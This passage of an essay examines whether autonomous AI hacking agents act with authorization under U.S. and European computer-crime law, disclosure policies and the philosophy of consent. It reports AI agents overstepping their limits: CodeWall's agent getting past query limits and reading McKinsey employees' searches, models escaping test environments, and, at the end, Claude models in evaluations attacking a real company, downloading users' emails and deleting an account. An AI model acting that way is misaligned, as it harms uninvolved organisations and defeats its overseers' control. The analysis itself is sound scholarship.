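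A defendant could argue that nobody accessed the hospital's computers, since the agent is not a person and no person sent it there, and could cite the rule of lenity in support. Accepting this argument would make the least supervised, and most dangerous, way to run an agent the safest legally. The Perplexity opinion does not require that result, and the panel's caution about more autonomous agents weighs against it.

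The more convincing view is that the operator accessed the hospital's system. The operator chose the goal, started the agent and left it free to select targets. Courts have attributed access to a person on similar facts. The Second Circuit upheld Robert Morris's conviction even though he did not pick the individual computers that his self-copying program entered. Letting an agent choose its targets is a broader decision than the one Amazon's customer made, but it is still the operator's decision.

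CodeWall's own case is easier because a person there seems to have approved the agent's choice of McKinsey. That person directed the access much as Amazon's customer does, even though the agent chose the later steps.

The answer may change when the operator and the developer are different companies. Suppose a retailer hires a security firm's agent to test the retailer's website. The agent runs on the firm's servers, finds a link to a payment supplier and breaks into the supplier's database. The retailer is the user, but it never asked for the break-in. The firm's computers contacted the supplier directly and its software selected the target, so neither of the facts that helped Perplexity would help the firm. A court could reasonably decide that the firm, not its customer, accessed the database.

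If the retailer had instead downloaded the agent and run it on its own computers, the retailer would more naturally count as the party that accessed the supplier's database. The CFAA also requires that the access be intentional. For either company, that would depend on what it knew about how the agent was likely to behave.

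## Whether a promise not to prosecute is permission

Since May 2022, the U.S. Justice Department has told its prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people who were doing good-faith security research, which means, roughly, testing done solely to find or fix flaws and designed to avoid harm. The policy does not make access without permission lawful. Belgium and Portugal have gone further and no longer treat some uninvited testing as a crime. Both kinds of protection matter most to an operator like CodeWall, whose claim to have the owner's permission is doubtful.

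### Which cases federal prosecutors may bring

The department already had a charging policy from 2014, but the public did not see it for two years. The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti Hacking Law* (2016) reports that the department released it because of a lawsuit in which the site's publisher was a plaintiff. At a hacker conference in 2026, Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, described how that policy was replaced. *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers* reports that he began with the prosecution of the programmer Aaron Swartz, which had left researchers and prosecutors deeply suspicious of each other. Months of weekly phone calls between the two groups eventually led to the 2022 policy.

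The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of the handbook for federal prosecutors dated 19 May 2022, sets three conditions for a charge of access without authorization:

- nobody with the power to do so had authorized the defendant to access the computer "under any circumstances";
- the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized;
- a prosecution would serve the department's goals for enforcing the CFAA.

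The first condition helps an operator who relies on a disclosure policy. If McKinsey had opened Lilli to testers who kept a person in charge of their tools, CodeWall would have broken that rule but would still have had authorization under some circumstances, so this charge would seem to be unavailable. If Lilli was out of scope, the condition does not help CodeWall.

A charge of exceeding authorized access is harder to bring. Software must divide the computer into areas, such as accounts or databases, and the defendant must have entered an area that was unconditionally off limits. The Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether written rules can put an area off limits. For its own cases, the department has mostly decided that they cannot. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaching the terms of service of a website open to the public, even if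 it requires registration. They also may not argue that a user automatically lost authorization by breaking a condition in a written policy. The exception is a policy that bans someone from particular files or databases in all circumstances.

These rules partly settle how federal prosecutors should treat limits on personal data. GitHub's rule that testers must stop when they come across personal information is a condition on conduct, so breaking it should not lead to this charge. AlixPartners' refusal to authorize any access to client data looks more like the exception, as long as software also separates that data from the rest. CodeWall would still have reason to worry, because the department's example of a proper case is a user who may access only one account and gets into someone else's. At McKinsey, the agent used a second flaw to fetch individual employees' records, which is similar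 unless McKinsey's policy had opened those records to testers.

An owner can still withdraw permission expressly, for example in a cease-and-desist letter, but the defendant must "receive and understand" it. A refusal that a website sends only to the agent may not meet this standard, so an owner who wants to stop an agent should write to its operator.

### What the defendant must have known

Prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorized. The department lists three kinds of evidence: technology intended to limit access, "however unsuccessfully"; messages telling the defendant to stay out; and the defendant's own words or behaviour. A barrier counts even if it fails, so a prosecutor could cite the limits on database queries that the agent got past at McKinsey.

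But this evidence is less informative when nobody is watching the agent. A person who gets past a barrier usually knows it was there, whereas an agent's operator may learn of it only from the log the next day. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the operator knew beforehand, such as the agent's instructions or an earlier run that went wrong.

Bailey thinks this is a serious obstacle in some cases. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked him about AI companies' agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he answered. Nobody at those companies had told an agent to hack anyone, whereas CodeWall built an agent to attack systems and seems to have approved McKinsey as the target, so Bailey's doubt applies much less to CodeWall. He also argued at the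 conference that an operator can become accountable by continuing to run a model after learning how it behaves.

### Good-faith research, element by element

Even when prosecutors could prove a case, they should decline it if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to be. The department took its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office. It has three elements:

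- The person accesses a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw.
- The person works in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- The person uses the resulting information "primarily" to make that class of devices, machines or online services, or the people who use them, safer or more secure.

The owner's permission is not an element. CodeWall could therefore qualify even if McKinsey had never opened Lilli to testing.

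An agent's choice of target does not obviously change whose purpose counts. The department asks what the defendant intended, and a defendant is a person or a company. An operator who wants to find flaws in other people's systems and report them has a research purpose, even if the agent chose the targets. But delegating the choice leaves less evidence of that purpose. A researcher who tests a hospital's booking system can explain why she suspected a flaw there, whereas Price can point only to his selection rule, which favoured high-profile organisations.

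The conduct must also be research, whatever the operator intended. If an agent confirms a flaw and then copies a client list because the list seems useful for its goal, only confirming the flaw is research, even if the operator meant well.

Whether a product demonstration qualifies depends mainly on the word "solely". Since CodeWall used the McKinsey episode to promote its services, a strict prosecutor could say that it broke in partly to get an advertisement. But most researchers get something out of their work, such as a bounty, a conference talk or a job, and a definition that excluded all of them would protect hardly anyone. The definition also leaves room for some publicity, because although the access must be solely for testing, the information need only be used primarily for security. The department's example of bad faith is a person who looks for flaws to extort the owner. CodeWall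 reported the flaw and published only after McKinsey had fixed it.

The more sensible reading is that a demonstration can qualify if the desire for publicity did not shape the test. On that reading, CodeWall's main problem is again the employees' search histories, which made the story more dramatic but were not needed to prove the flaw.

The element on harm concerns how the operator designed the work, so a careful test that goes wrong can still qualify. An operator who is not watching the agent cannot step in when a patient's record appears, and so has to arrange safeguards in advance. These could include a fixed list of permitted systems, a cap on the number of records retrieved and a control that halts the run when personal data appears. Limits that the agent cannot override are better evidence of a design meant to avoid harm than a sentence in its instructions.

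CodeWall's agent could have changed Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall's position would be stronger if it had blocked the agent from making such changes than if the agent never tried. People can also be harmed without any damage to a system, and an employee may reasonably feel harmed if a stranger's software has read their private searches.

Recent Justice Department guidance on companies' use of AI suggests what prosecutors may ask such an operator. Attorney General Todd Blanche issued it on 3 December 2026 with the department's Super Intelligence Task Force. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, prosecutors should examine what a company permitted its AI to do, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls suited the risks. They should also ask whether the company's records allow a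 reliable account of what people and the system did. A company that arranges for its model provider to keep no prompts or outputs may have to justify that choice.

Blanche's memo warns that telling a system to "follow the law" does not by itself make a compliance program effective (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). By the same reasoning, telling an agent to "stay within the disclosure policy" would be weak evidence of a design to avoid harm. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced the guidance, one of the task force's chairs urged companies to "scope agent authority" and "monitor impact in real time". An operator who is asleep is not monitoring in real time, though automatic monitoring might be enough.

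Blanche's guidance creates no new legal duties, and it concerns companies' compliance programs, not the definition of good-faith research. Robinson reports that, under the guidance, unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make its operator criminally liable, but delegating a task to the system does not protect anyone from liability.

### What the charging policy does not protect against

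When the Department of Justice announced the policy in 2022, it warned that a claim to be doing security research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith. Even a defendant who acted in good faith cannot enforce the policy in court, because the department wrote it "solely for the guidance of attorneys for the government". *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (Dissent, 2022) quotes the journalist Brian Krebs, who reported that legal experts still advised researchers to be cautious for this reason.

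The main checks on prosecutors are inside the Justice Department. Prosecutors must consult its computer-crime section before bringing CFAA charges. If the section recommends in writing against a case, they may have to inform the Deputy Attorney General's office before charging anyway. If the charge is exceeding authorized access, they need that office's approval to override the recommendation. These steps probably prevent some bad cases, but a researcher cannot force prosecutors to follow them.

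The policy also covers only federal criminal charges under the CFAA. Many states have their own version of the law, as MIT's *Vulnerability Disclosure Research Law SLIC* points out, and state prosecutors can apply it. McKinsey could still bring a civil suit. A company's promise not to sue is in one respect more dependable than the department's policy. A court may hold the company to its promise if a tester relied on it, whereas the department has expressly ruled out such reliance.

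A future administration could withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Because the policy governs the decision to charge, its withdrawal could expose people to prosecution for research they did while it was in force. They could argue that this was unfair, but the department's disclaimer would make that argument difficult.

After four years, the promise not to prosecute does not seem to have removed researchers' fears. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, July 2026) describes researchers who abandoned work, stockpiled flaws or left the field because of anti-hacking laws, including the CFAA and Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

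### The June 2026 executive order

The department does not appear to have amended the policy. The disclose.io newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in February that the policy was still in effect and unchanged. In October, Johnson quoted the policy's knowledge requirement from the department's website.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to "unlawfully access data or information" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

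The words "illegally", "unlawfully" and "without authorization" do not settle the main question. If a disclosure policy authorizes an agent's access, the order does not make that access a crime. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, likewise concludes that the order does not expand the CFAA. The order also does not mention good-faith research, so the instruction to decline prosecution in such cases still applies.

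The order may matter more in doubtful cases. Among other factors, prosecutors weigh whether a case has extra deterrent value because it involves a new area of crime or a novel technique. Intrusions by AI agents can easily fit that description, and the President has now made them a priority. A prosecutor who is unsure whether a product demonstration was "solely" research has more reason than before to bring the case. The department also has more staff time for the subject, or at least more coordination. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that the new task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

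The same order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, so the administration is not hostile to AI that looks for flaws. But participation is voluntary, and nothing in the order allows an outsider to scan a company without its consent.

### The copyright exemption

Under U.S. copyright law, the government can grant three-year exemptions from section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans bypassing technical protections. One of these exemptions permits some good-faith security research. While it is in force, research that meets its terms does not violate the ban, so a copyright owner cannot sue over the bypass under section 1201, as the owner still could if a prosecutor had only promised not to bring charges.

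The exemption is narrow, however. According to disclose.io's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, the researcher must own and possess the device and test it away from systems in live use. Under the exemption, an operator could have an agent reverse-engineer the software of a router on a workbench. The exemption would not cover the same agent inside Lilli, and it has no effect on a CFAA claim in either case.

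This history helps explain why the department's definition is hard to apply to CodeWall. The definition came from a rulemaking about devices that researchers mostly owned, where it had to distinguish honest from dishonest research. The department applied it to other people's computers, whose owners may strongly object even to an honest tester.

By early September 2026, four petitioners, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, had asked the Copyright Office to renew the exemption, and nobody had filed an objection. The comment period ran until 28 September. *Policy Pulse* (2026) described renewal as likely.

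### Permission by statute

Belgium's cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024 gives uninvited testers much firmer protection than a promise not to prosecute, because a tester who meets its conditions has a legal justification for acts such as unauthorized access. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) explains that the law can protect ethical hackers from criminal liability even if the organisation never consented to the test. According to vLex's *Protecting Ethical Hackers Under Belgian Law*, this includes cases where the organisation has no disclosure policy or the tester goes beyond the one it has.

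The conditions are strict. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB* lists these among them:

- The tester must act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm.
- The tester must do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw.
- Within 24 hours of discovery, the tester must notify both the organisation and the centre, and must send them a full report within 72 hours.
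- The tester must not publish the flaw without the centre's agreement.

The law covers "any natural or legal person", so a company that operates an agent can qualify. None of the listed conditions requires a person to approve each step, and an agent could easily follow the centre's advice to identify itself and keep a log. The deadlines are a bigger problem, because if an agent finds a flaw on Friday night and its operator looks at the results on Monday, the first deadline may already have passed. An agent that chooses its own targets also needs a list of organisations to avoid, because testing the police, the defence ministry or certain nuclear sites requires a written agreement beforehand.

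An operation like the one at McKinsey would probably fail these conditions. CodeWall emailed McKinsey the day after the agent got in, but the agent went on from the first flaw to individual employees' records, and the Belgian centre tells testers not to examine how far they can penetrate a system. Testers also may not use a flaw for their own benefit without the organisation's contractual agreement, which makes a sales pitch risky. Belgium therefore offers stronger protection than the U.S. policy, but to a narrower group of testers. The protection applies only under Belgian law, so an agent can lose it by following a link to a server in another country.

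Portugal amended its cybercrime law by a decree that took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) translates the new article's title as "Acts Not Considered Offenses Due to Public Interest in Cybersecurity". The article can exempt unauthorized access and the interception of data if the tester acted solely to identify vulnerabilities and improve security. Testers must also report immediately to the national cybersecurity centre, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. The word "solely" raises the same doubt about product demonstrations as in the United States, but a Portuguese defendant can at least ask a court to resolve it.

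Latvia's defence ministry took a different approach in July 2026, when it published a proposal to let a person probe the systems of important service providers and critical infrastructure. According to the August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), the person's actions must be necessary for finding, verifying and reporting a flaw, must not place a disproportionate burden on the system, and must not endanger its security, data or operation. The proposal's operative text does not mention the person's intent.

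*Policy Pulse* objects that a researcher can act carefully and still lose protection because a fragile system crashed. One advantage of conditions of this kind for autonomous agents is that nobody needs to work out whose purpose counts. A hospital whose booking system has failed also has little reason to care what the operator intended. But the ministry's explanatory note says that testers must refrain from any action they are not certain is safe. An operator can't be certain about steps that the agent has not yet chosen, so the rule would in practice exclude many agents.

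The Latvian draft also leaves criminal law as it is. The ministry reasons in its note that permitted testing would not count as criminal access, but the note does not bind prosecutors or courts. If parliament adopted the draft in this form, researchers would depend on courts to read the new statute's permission into the criminal law.

| Rule | Legal effect | Who is covered | Intent | Could it cover an agent's operator? |
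|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. charging policy | Prosecutors should decline the case | Any defendant, including a company | Solely research | Yes, even without the owner's permission |
| U.S. copyright exemption | Lifts the ban on bypassing protections | Researchers working on their own devices | Good-faith research | Only for tests on its own devices |
| Belgium | Justifies acts that would otherwise be crimes | Any natural or legal person | No fraud or intent to harm | Yes, if it meets the limits and deadlines |
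| Portugal | Exempts the act from punishment | Security researchers and ethical hackers | Solely to find flaws and improve security | Probably an individual; less clear for a company |
| Latvia (draft) | Permits testing, but leaves criminal law unchanged | "A person" | None required | In principle, but at the operator's risk |

A German draft law from July 2026 would require the federal cybersecurity agency to pass vulnerabilities, including unfixed ones, to the foreign intelligence service. *Policy Pulse* warns that researchers may stop trusting the agency. The draft does not address testers' criminal liability, but it could make researchers less willing to report flaws. This matters for the Belgian and Portuguese model, which requires testers to report to a national authority.

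Britain does not yet have a draft defence. Members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, but it would only require the government to report, within twelve months, on whether good-faith researchers need a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. By 3 September 2026 the committee considering the bill had not reached the amendment and had one more sitting scheduled. For now, CodeWall's position under British law depends on McKinsey's consent.

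## Whether an owner can consent to acts no person chose

A court decides whether an agent's access was lawful by interpreting a statute. The moral question is whether the system owner, or anyone else, has a fair complaint against the operator. Kerr and Grimmelmann based their legal accounts partly on ideas about trespass and consent. Philosophers have studied consent directly, mostly in cases of surgery, sex and borrowed property, and much of what they say also applies to an owner who gives permission in advance to people they will never meet.

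### What consent does and what it requires

Consent turns an act that would wrong someone into one that does not. In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson describes it as a limited exception to a right. A person who consents keeps the right but allows certain people to do certain things.

To give effective consent, a person normally needs authority over the matter, enough knowledge of what they are permitting, and freedom to refuse. The act must also fall within the scope of the consent. There is disagreement about how demanding these conditions are. Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* lists among the subject's main questions how informed, free and competent the giver must be.

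A public disclosure policy meets the condition of authority for the owner's own computers. It usually meets the condition of freedom to refuse too, if the owner publishes it before anyone tests. That freedom is more doubtful when a tester asks for permission afterwards, as CodeWall did at McKinsey, because a company whose database a stranger has already opened may feel it has little choice, even if nobody has threatened it. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, argues that consent has to come before the act anyway, since its purpose is to let people know in advance what they may do.

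Lack of knowledge looks like a bigger obstacle, because the company cannot know who will come or what they will try. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue samples for future research, have the same problem, since donors agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. Manson thinks their consent can be valid, because everyone who consents to anything is ignorant of countless details and needs to understand only the *kind* of act. The medical-ethics doctrine of informed consent often demands more, obliging doctors and researchers to supply specific information. A company that drafts a policy with its lawyers needs less protection than a patient, so the looser standard seems fair.

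*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that both parties must share an understanding of how the consent has changed what each may do. An owner and a tester who never speak can get that understanding only from the published text. Bolinger adds that in a large and varied public, probably only very conventional signals will work. Standard safe harbor clauses are useful because testers everywhere have learned what they mean, but no such convention exists yet for agents.

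### The owner's intention or the published words

Suppose a woman lets a friend stay in her summer home while she is away. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard asks whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog.

On one account, whether the owner has consented depends on what she intended to allow. This gives her full control over her property, but it would make a disclosure policy nearly useless, because testers cannot see what the owner intended. If the owner is a company, it may also be unclear whose intention counts, since the lawyer who drafted the clause and the engineers who asked for it may have meant to allow different things.

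In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that the scope of consent depends on the evidence about how to interpret it. Suppose a woman tells a friend, "Please bring your dog," believing the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. On Dougherty's account, as Woodard explains, she has permitted the Labrador, even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house.

The evidence of what an owner has consented to includes more than her words. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes a principle from Dougherty. Under this principle, consent that someone has given and not withdrawn covers an act if that reading is supported both by the evidence already available to the recipient and by the evidence the recipient would have after making the inquiries he or she had a duty to make.

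Bolinger defends a similar conclusion by asking what consent is for. In Bolinger's example, Arnold wants an operation that would improve his life, and Beth is a surgeon who wants to avoid wronging anyone. If Beth's permission depended on Arnold's state of mind, she could never be sure she had it and might refuse to operate. If it depends instead on what Arnold communicates, he bears the risk of a misunderstanding but can get his operation. An owner who publishes a safe harbor clause likewise accepts the risk of being misunderstood so that testers will be willing to test the system.

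On Bolinger's account, people can consent without meaning to, so Bolinger restricts which signals count. The community must generally know what the signal means, and people must be able to avoid sending it without undue burden. A clause that expressly authorizes testing meets both conditions. Silence about agents fails the first, since testers and companies plainly disagree about what it means. Bolinger also requires the recipient to look for a stronger signal when a mistake would mostly hurt the sender and asking is easy. An operator would therefore usually need to email the company before starting the agent.

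Both reviewers doubt that Dougherty's account works as it stands. Woodard finds it very demanding, because people would have to weigh conventions, stakes and personal history before they knew what they were allowed to do. Ichikawa objects that it merges two questions, whether someone consented and whether the other person took enough care to find out. Suppose you ask to use my yard and I say yes, but a passing train drowns out my answer. Ichikawa thinks I have consented, but you would still wrong me by going ahead without checking.

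Ichikawa's other main example is a foreign-trained doctor who works among people with a reputation for xenophobia. Under Dougherty's principle, the doctor would have to check each patient for a hidden objection, and operating without checking would be assault even if the patient had no objection. By the same reasoning, an operator could lose its permission merely because some companies dislike AI, which seems too strict.

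For public policies, the published words are the better guide, because a stranger has little else to rely on. But Ichikawa is right to keep the two questions separate. An operator who finds nothing about agents in a policy may or may not have permission, and either way it should ask the owner before running a risky test.

### Whether consent to testing covers every test

The simplest argument for the operator is that an owner who permits security testing permits a type of act, and so permits every instance of it. If I lend you my car, I do not know where you will turn, and you do not need to ask me each time. It makes no difference to me whether you or your navigation software chose the route. A particular step may therefore still be permitted even if no person chose it.

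Manson calls consent "open-but-bounded", meaning that it can cover acts the person giving it did not specify, but only within limits. A customer who asks for five red apples lets the shopkeeper pick any five, but has not asked for green ones. Likewise, a biobank donor who agrees to research has not agreed to have her data sold to an insurer. An agent that confirms a flaw by an unexpected route may still be testing, but it is no longer testing if it goes on to collect client lists.

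The main objection is that owners relied on limits they never wrote down. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such limits latent structural constraints, meaning practical difficulties that happen to keep some conduct rare. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because onlookers cannot see through it. Nobody needs a rule against looking until someone invents a cheap scanner. In the same way, owners could count on testers being few, slow and capable of judgment.

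*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a related problem with consent to the use of personal data in AI. Traditional consent assumes that uses will be specific, foreseeable and reversible, and generative AI makes all three assumptions less reliable. Reversibility is a particular problem for a system owner, who can withdraw a policy quickly but can't remove what an agent has already read from an operator's logs.

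Security testers used unpredictable tools long before language models. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that agents differ by combining unpredictability with open-ended effects and a much larger pool of possible users. A fuzzer, which feeds a program strange inputs to make it fail, is unpredictable in what it finds, but it produces only a list of findings. Limits elsewhere can compensate when a tool is unpredictable in only one respect, but with agents those other limits have weakened too.

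Manson illustrates an old puzzle, whether an unstated assumption narrows consent, with a patient who cannot bear the touch of anything Scottish. She agrees to a blood test without mentioning this, and the clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. If consent is purely a state of mind, the clinician has wronged her, though blamelessly, but if consent is something people communicate, he has not, because she could easily have spoken up. Manson does not settle the question but suggests that people should state wishes that differ from what everyone takes for granted.

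That suggestion favours owners with old policies. When most testers were people, a company that expected them to work at human speed and in human numbers was assuming the norm, so it didn't need to say so. But the objection gets weaker with time. Now that HackerOne's hackbot rules are in force, a company that reissues its policy should expect agents to read it. If the new policy still doesn't mention them, the omission is better evidence that the company accepts them.

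Surden's conclusion also doesn't go as far as the objection requires. He urges policymakers to decide deliberately whether to replace a lost barrier with a legal one, and notes that such barriers also block harmless and useful conduct. For example, the shortage of human testers left many flaws unfound, so an owner might not want all the old limits back.

### Who takes up the invitation

Another argument against the operator is that only a being that can agree to terms and answer for them can accept an invitation. The blog post *Kukla on Sexual Negotiation (II)* (2019) explains the philosopher Rebecca Kukla's view that an invitation is a distinct kind of speech act that welcomes someone but leaves them free to decline. Software may not be able to decline anything in this sense. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that philosophers usually explain action by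 an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI systems are not known to have such mental states.

The usual reply is that the operator accepts the owner's invitation and uses the agent as a means. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) supports this by describing AI agents as "fundamentally software", despite comparisons with human workers. A further argument is that consent releases someone from a duty, so if an agent has no duties, consent cannot release it from anything. On this view, the operator has the duty to stay out of the computer and receives any permission to enter it.

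But this reply requires the operator to know about the permission. An agent might find a company at 3 a.m., read its policy and start testing while the operator is asleep. Dougherty counts evidence available to the recipient, even if the recipient is unaware of it, so the sleeping operator could have the company's consent. Woodard denies that people can justify what they did by pointing to consent they did not know about. Her view is more persuasive here. Unless the operator had set the agent up to check reliably for permission, it risked entering without permission and was lucky to have it.

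It is also uncertain how far an operator can be held responsible for what it did not foresee. *Agentic AI* (2025) recalls two well-known worries. A "responsibility gap" arises when a system makes decisions that even its manufacturer could not reliably predict. In a "moral crumple zone", people blame a human who had little control, such as the person sitting in a self-driving car when it crashes.

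An operator who launches an attack agent is in a weaker position than that passenger because the operator chose to start a dangerous process without supervision. Happe and colleagues hold that users remain responsible for the foreseeable acts they delegate, unless someone has hidden a backdoor or malicious instructions in the system. Even an operator who cannot foresee each step can foresee that some may go beyond the policy.

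### People who never agreed

An owner's consent does not waive other people's rights. Manson notes that a person can normally waive only the duties that others owe to that person. Parents can consent for their own young children, but not for anyone else's. If a hospital lets a tester into its computers, the hospital can no longer complain of trespass, but patients can still complain if the tester reads their records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the more general question of whose consent governs an agent's effects on people who never dealt with it.

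Operators can reply that testing protects those same patients, since a criminal who found the flaw first would do far more harm. The potential benefit is real. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's report of 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, while it was using an AI model to look for flaws, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. But Mozilla was examining its own code, which exposed nobody's private records. Much of the benefit of AI testing is available without exposing third parties to harm.

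The reply also justifies the act by something other than consent. In Bolinger's example, you may take someone's mug without asking if you need it to save a life and the owner would hardly be inconvenienced. That justification covers only what the emergency requires. It might cover a tester who opens one patient's record because there is no other way to confirm a serious flaw, but not an agent that reads a thousand records or could have used a test account.

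Perhaps the patients have agreed indirectly. People who give a hospital their data presumably want it to test its security, and might accept that a professional bound to secrecy will occasionally see a file. They seem less likely to accept the same from any stranger's unsupervised software. Even if no person looked at the records, they may be stored in the operator's logs, and if the agent depends on another company's model, they have probably passed through that company's servers as well.

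Third parties' interests limit what any disclosure policy can permit. For example, a policy that opened all patient records to testing would not make it right for a tester to read them.

### Twenty testers and 5,000 agents

In this hypothetical example, a company writes its policy expecting about 20 human testers a month. Each tester may send one request a second and retrieve up to five records to prove a flaw. A typical person tests for ten hours a month and files one report, which takes the company half an hour to review. Then 5,000 agents run continuously for 30 days, each keeping to the same limits and filing one report.

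| Invented monthly figures | 20 people | 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest load, in requests per second | 20 | 5,000 |
| Total requests, at most | 720,000 | About 13 billion |
| Customer records retrieved, at most | 100 | 25,000 |
| Staff time to review reports | 10 hours | 2,500 hours |

A website that can handle 2,000 requests a second goes down when agents together send more than that, even if no agent has broken a rule. Permission for each agent's requests does not imply permission for all of them together, just as anyone on a bus may take the last free seat, but not everyone may take it at once.

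The case is easy if one operator runs all 5,000 agents. Operators defend themselves by saying that they have permission and the agent is only their tool. If so, the operator is the tester, and the limit of one request a second applies to the operator's whole fleet, not to each agent separately.

The question is harder if 5,000 strangers run one agent each, because the website would fail with or without any particular one of them. Spiekermann (2014) observes in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* that it is difficult to judge acts and assign responsibility when each act is nearly harmless but millions of them together do harm. Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if its own contribution is negligible. He later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together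 Do* (1988), that "we never need to appeal" to the effects of what people do together.

We can judge the 5,000 strangers by consent without settling that dispute. The company's rate limit shows that it cares about the load on its website, so an operator who knows that thousands of others are active has good evidence that the company did not mean to permit one more agent. Operators still have permission if they have no way of knowing this. Usually only the company can see the total, so it is up to the company to announce a cap or suspend the program, after which nobody can rely on the old terms.

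Something close to this has already happened to Wikipedia, which lets anyone read and copy its content. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which nearby data centres store, while bots also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the core data centre. The staff summarized the problem as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not", and in a set of slides Wikimedia said it expects those who reuse its content to support the infrastructure in proportion to their use.

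An editor commenting on the article said that Wikimedia was partly to blame because it had offered no bulk download of its image collection for over a decade. That is a fair criticism of an owner who invites everyone but provides only limited access. The lack of a bulk download does not entitle visitors to overload the site once they know about the problem.

Reports can overwhelm an owner as well. Happe and colleagues describe how the share of valid security reports sent to cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025 as AI-generated submissions increased sharply. The project stopped paying bounties in early 2026. The reports then improved, and the maintainers were "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports". People can test cURL on their own machines, so nobody needed permission to access someone else's, but even correct reports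 left the maintainers short of time.

### Where the law and morality separate

An operator can stay within the law and still wrong the owner. If a court held that a policy's silence about agents amounted to authorization, it would rule for an operator who suspected the owner would object and decided not to ask. On Ichikawa's view, the owner could still fairly complain of carelessness. The same is true of an operator who adds another agent to a website it knows is failing, as long as no rule forbids it.

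Consent can also be morally valid but legally unrecognized, because courts need public evidence of it and the people involved may not. Suppose a company's head of security phones a tester she has known for years and tells him he may include the payroll system. She has the authority to permit this, but the written policy still excludes payroll. Bolinger argues that private understandings like this can create a real moral permission, but that the law should presume there was none if outsiders cannot verify it. The tester might lose in court, but the company would have no moral complaint against him.

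An operator can also be blameless and still owe the owner something. In another of Bolinger's cases, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form with a patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign. There has been a mix-up, and the patient never agreed. The doctor is not to blame for operating, but she has still wronged the patient and owes compensation. An operator whose agent relies on a convincing forgery of a company's policy is in a similar position. It may have a good defence to a criminal charge, but it should still tell the company what the agent did and help repair any damage.

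## Whether agents can judge what they are permitted to do

A safe harbor clause usually covers only testing that complies with the policy. If nobody is watching the agent, its operator depends on it to read the policy's limits correctly and stop when it reaches one.

The best evidence on whether agents can judge what they are permitted to do comes from cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which agents strayed from their task and acted against real organisations. None of these agents relied on a disclosure policy, so the evidence is about how agents judge the scope of a task in general. But an agent that misjudges what its own operator wants may well be no better at judging what another organisation's policy permits.

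### Three Claude models and three real companies

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched the evaluation records of its own Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems.

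All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company. In four runs, it made no progress against the intended target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

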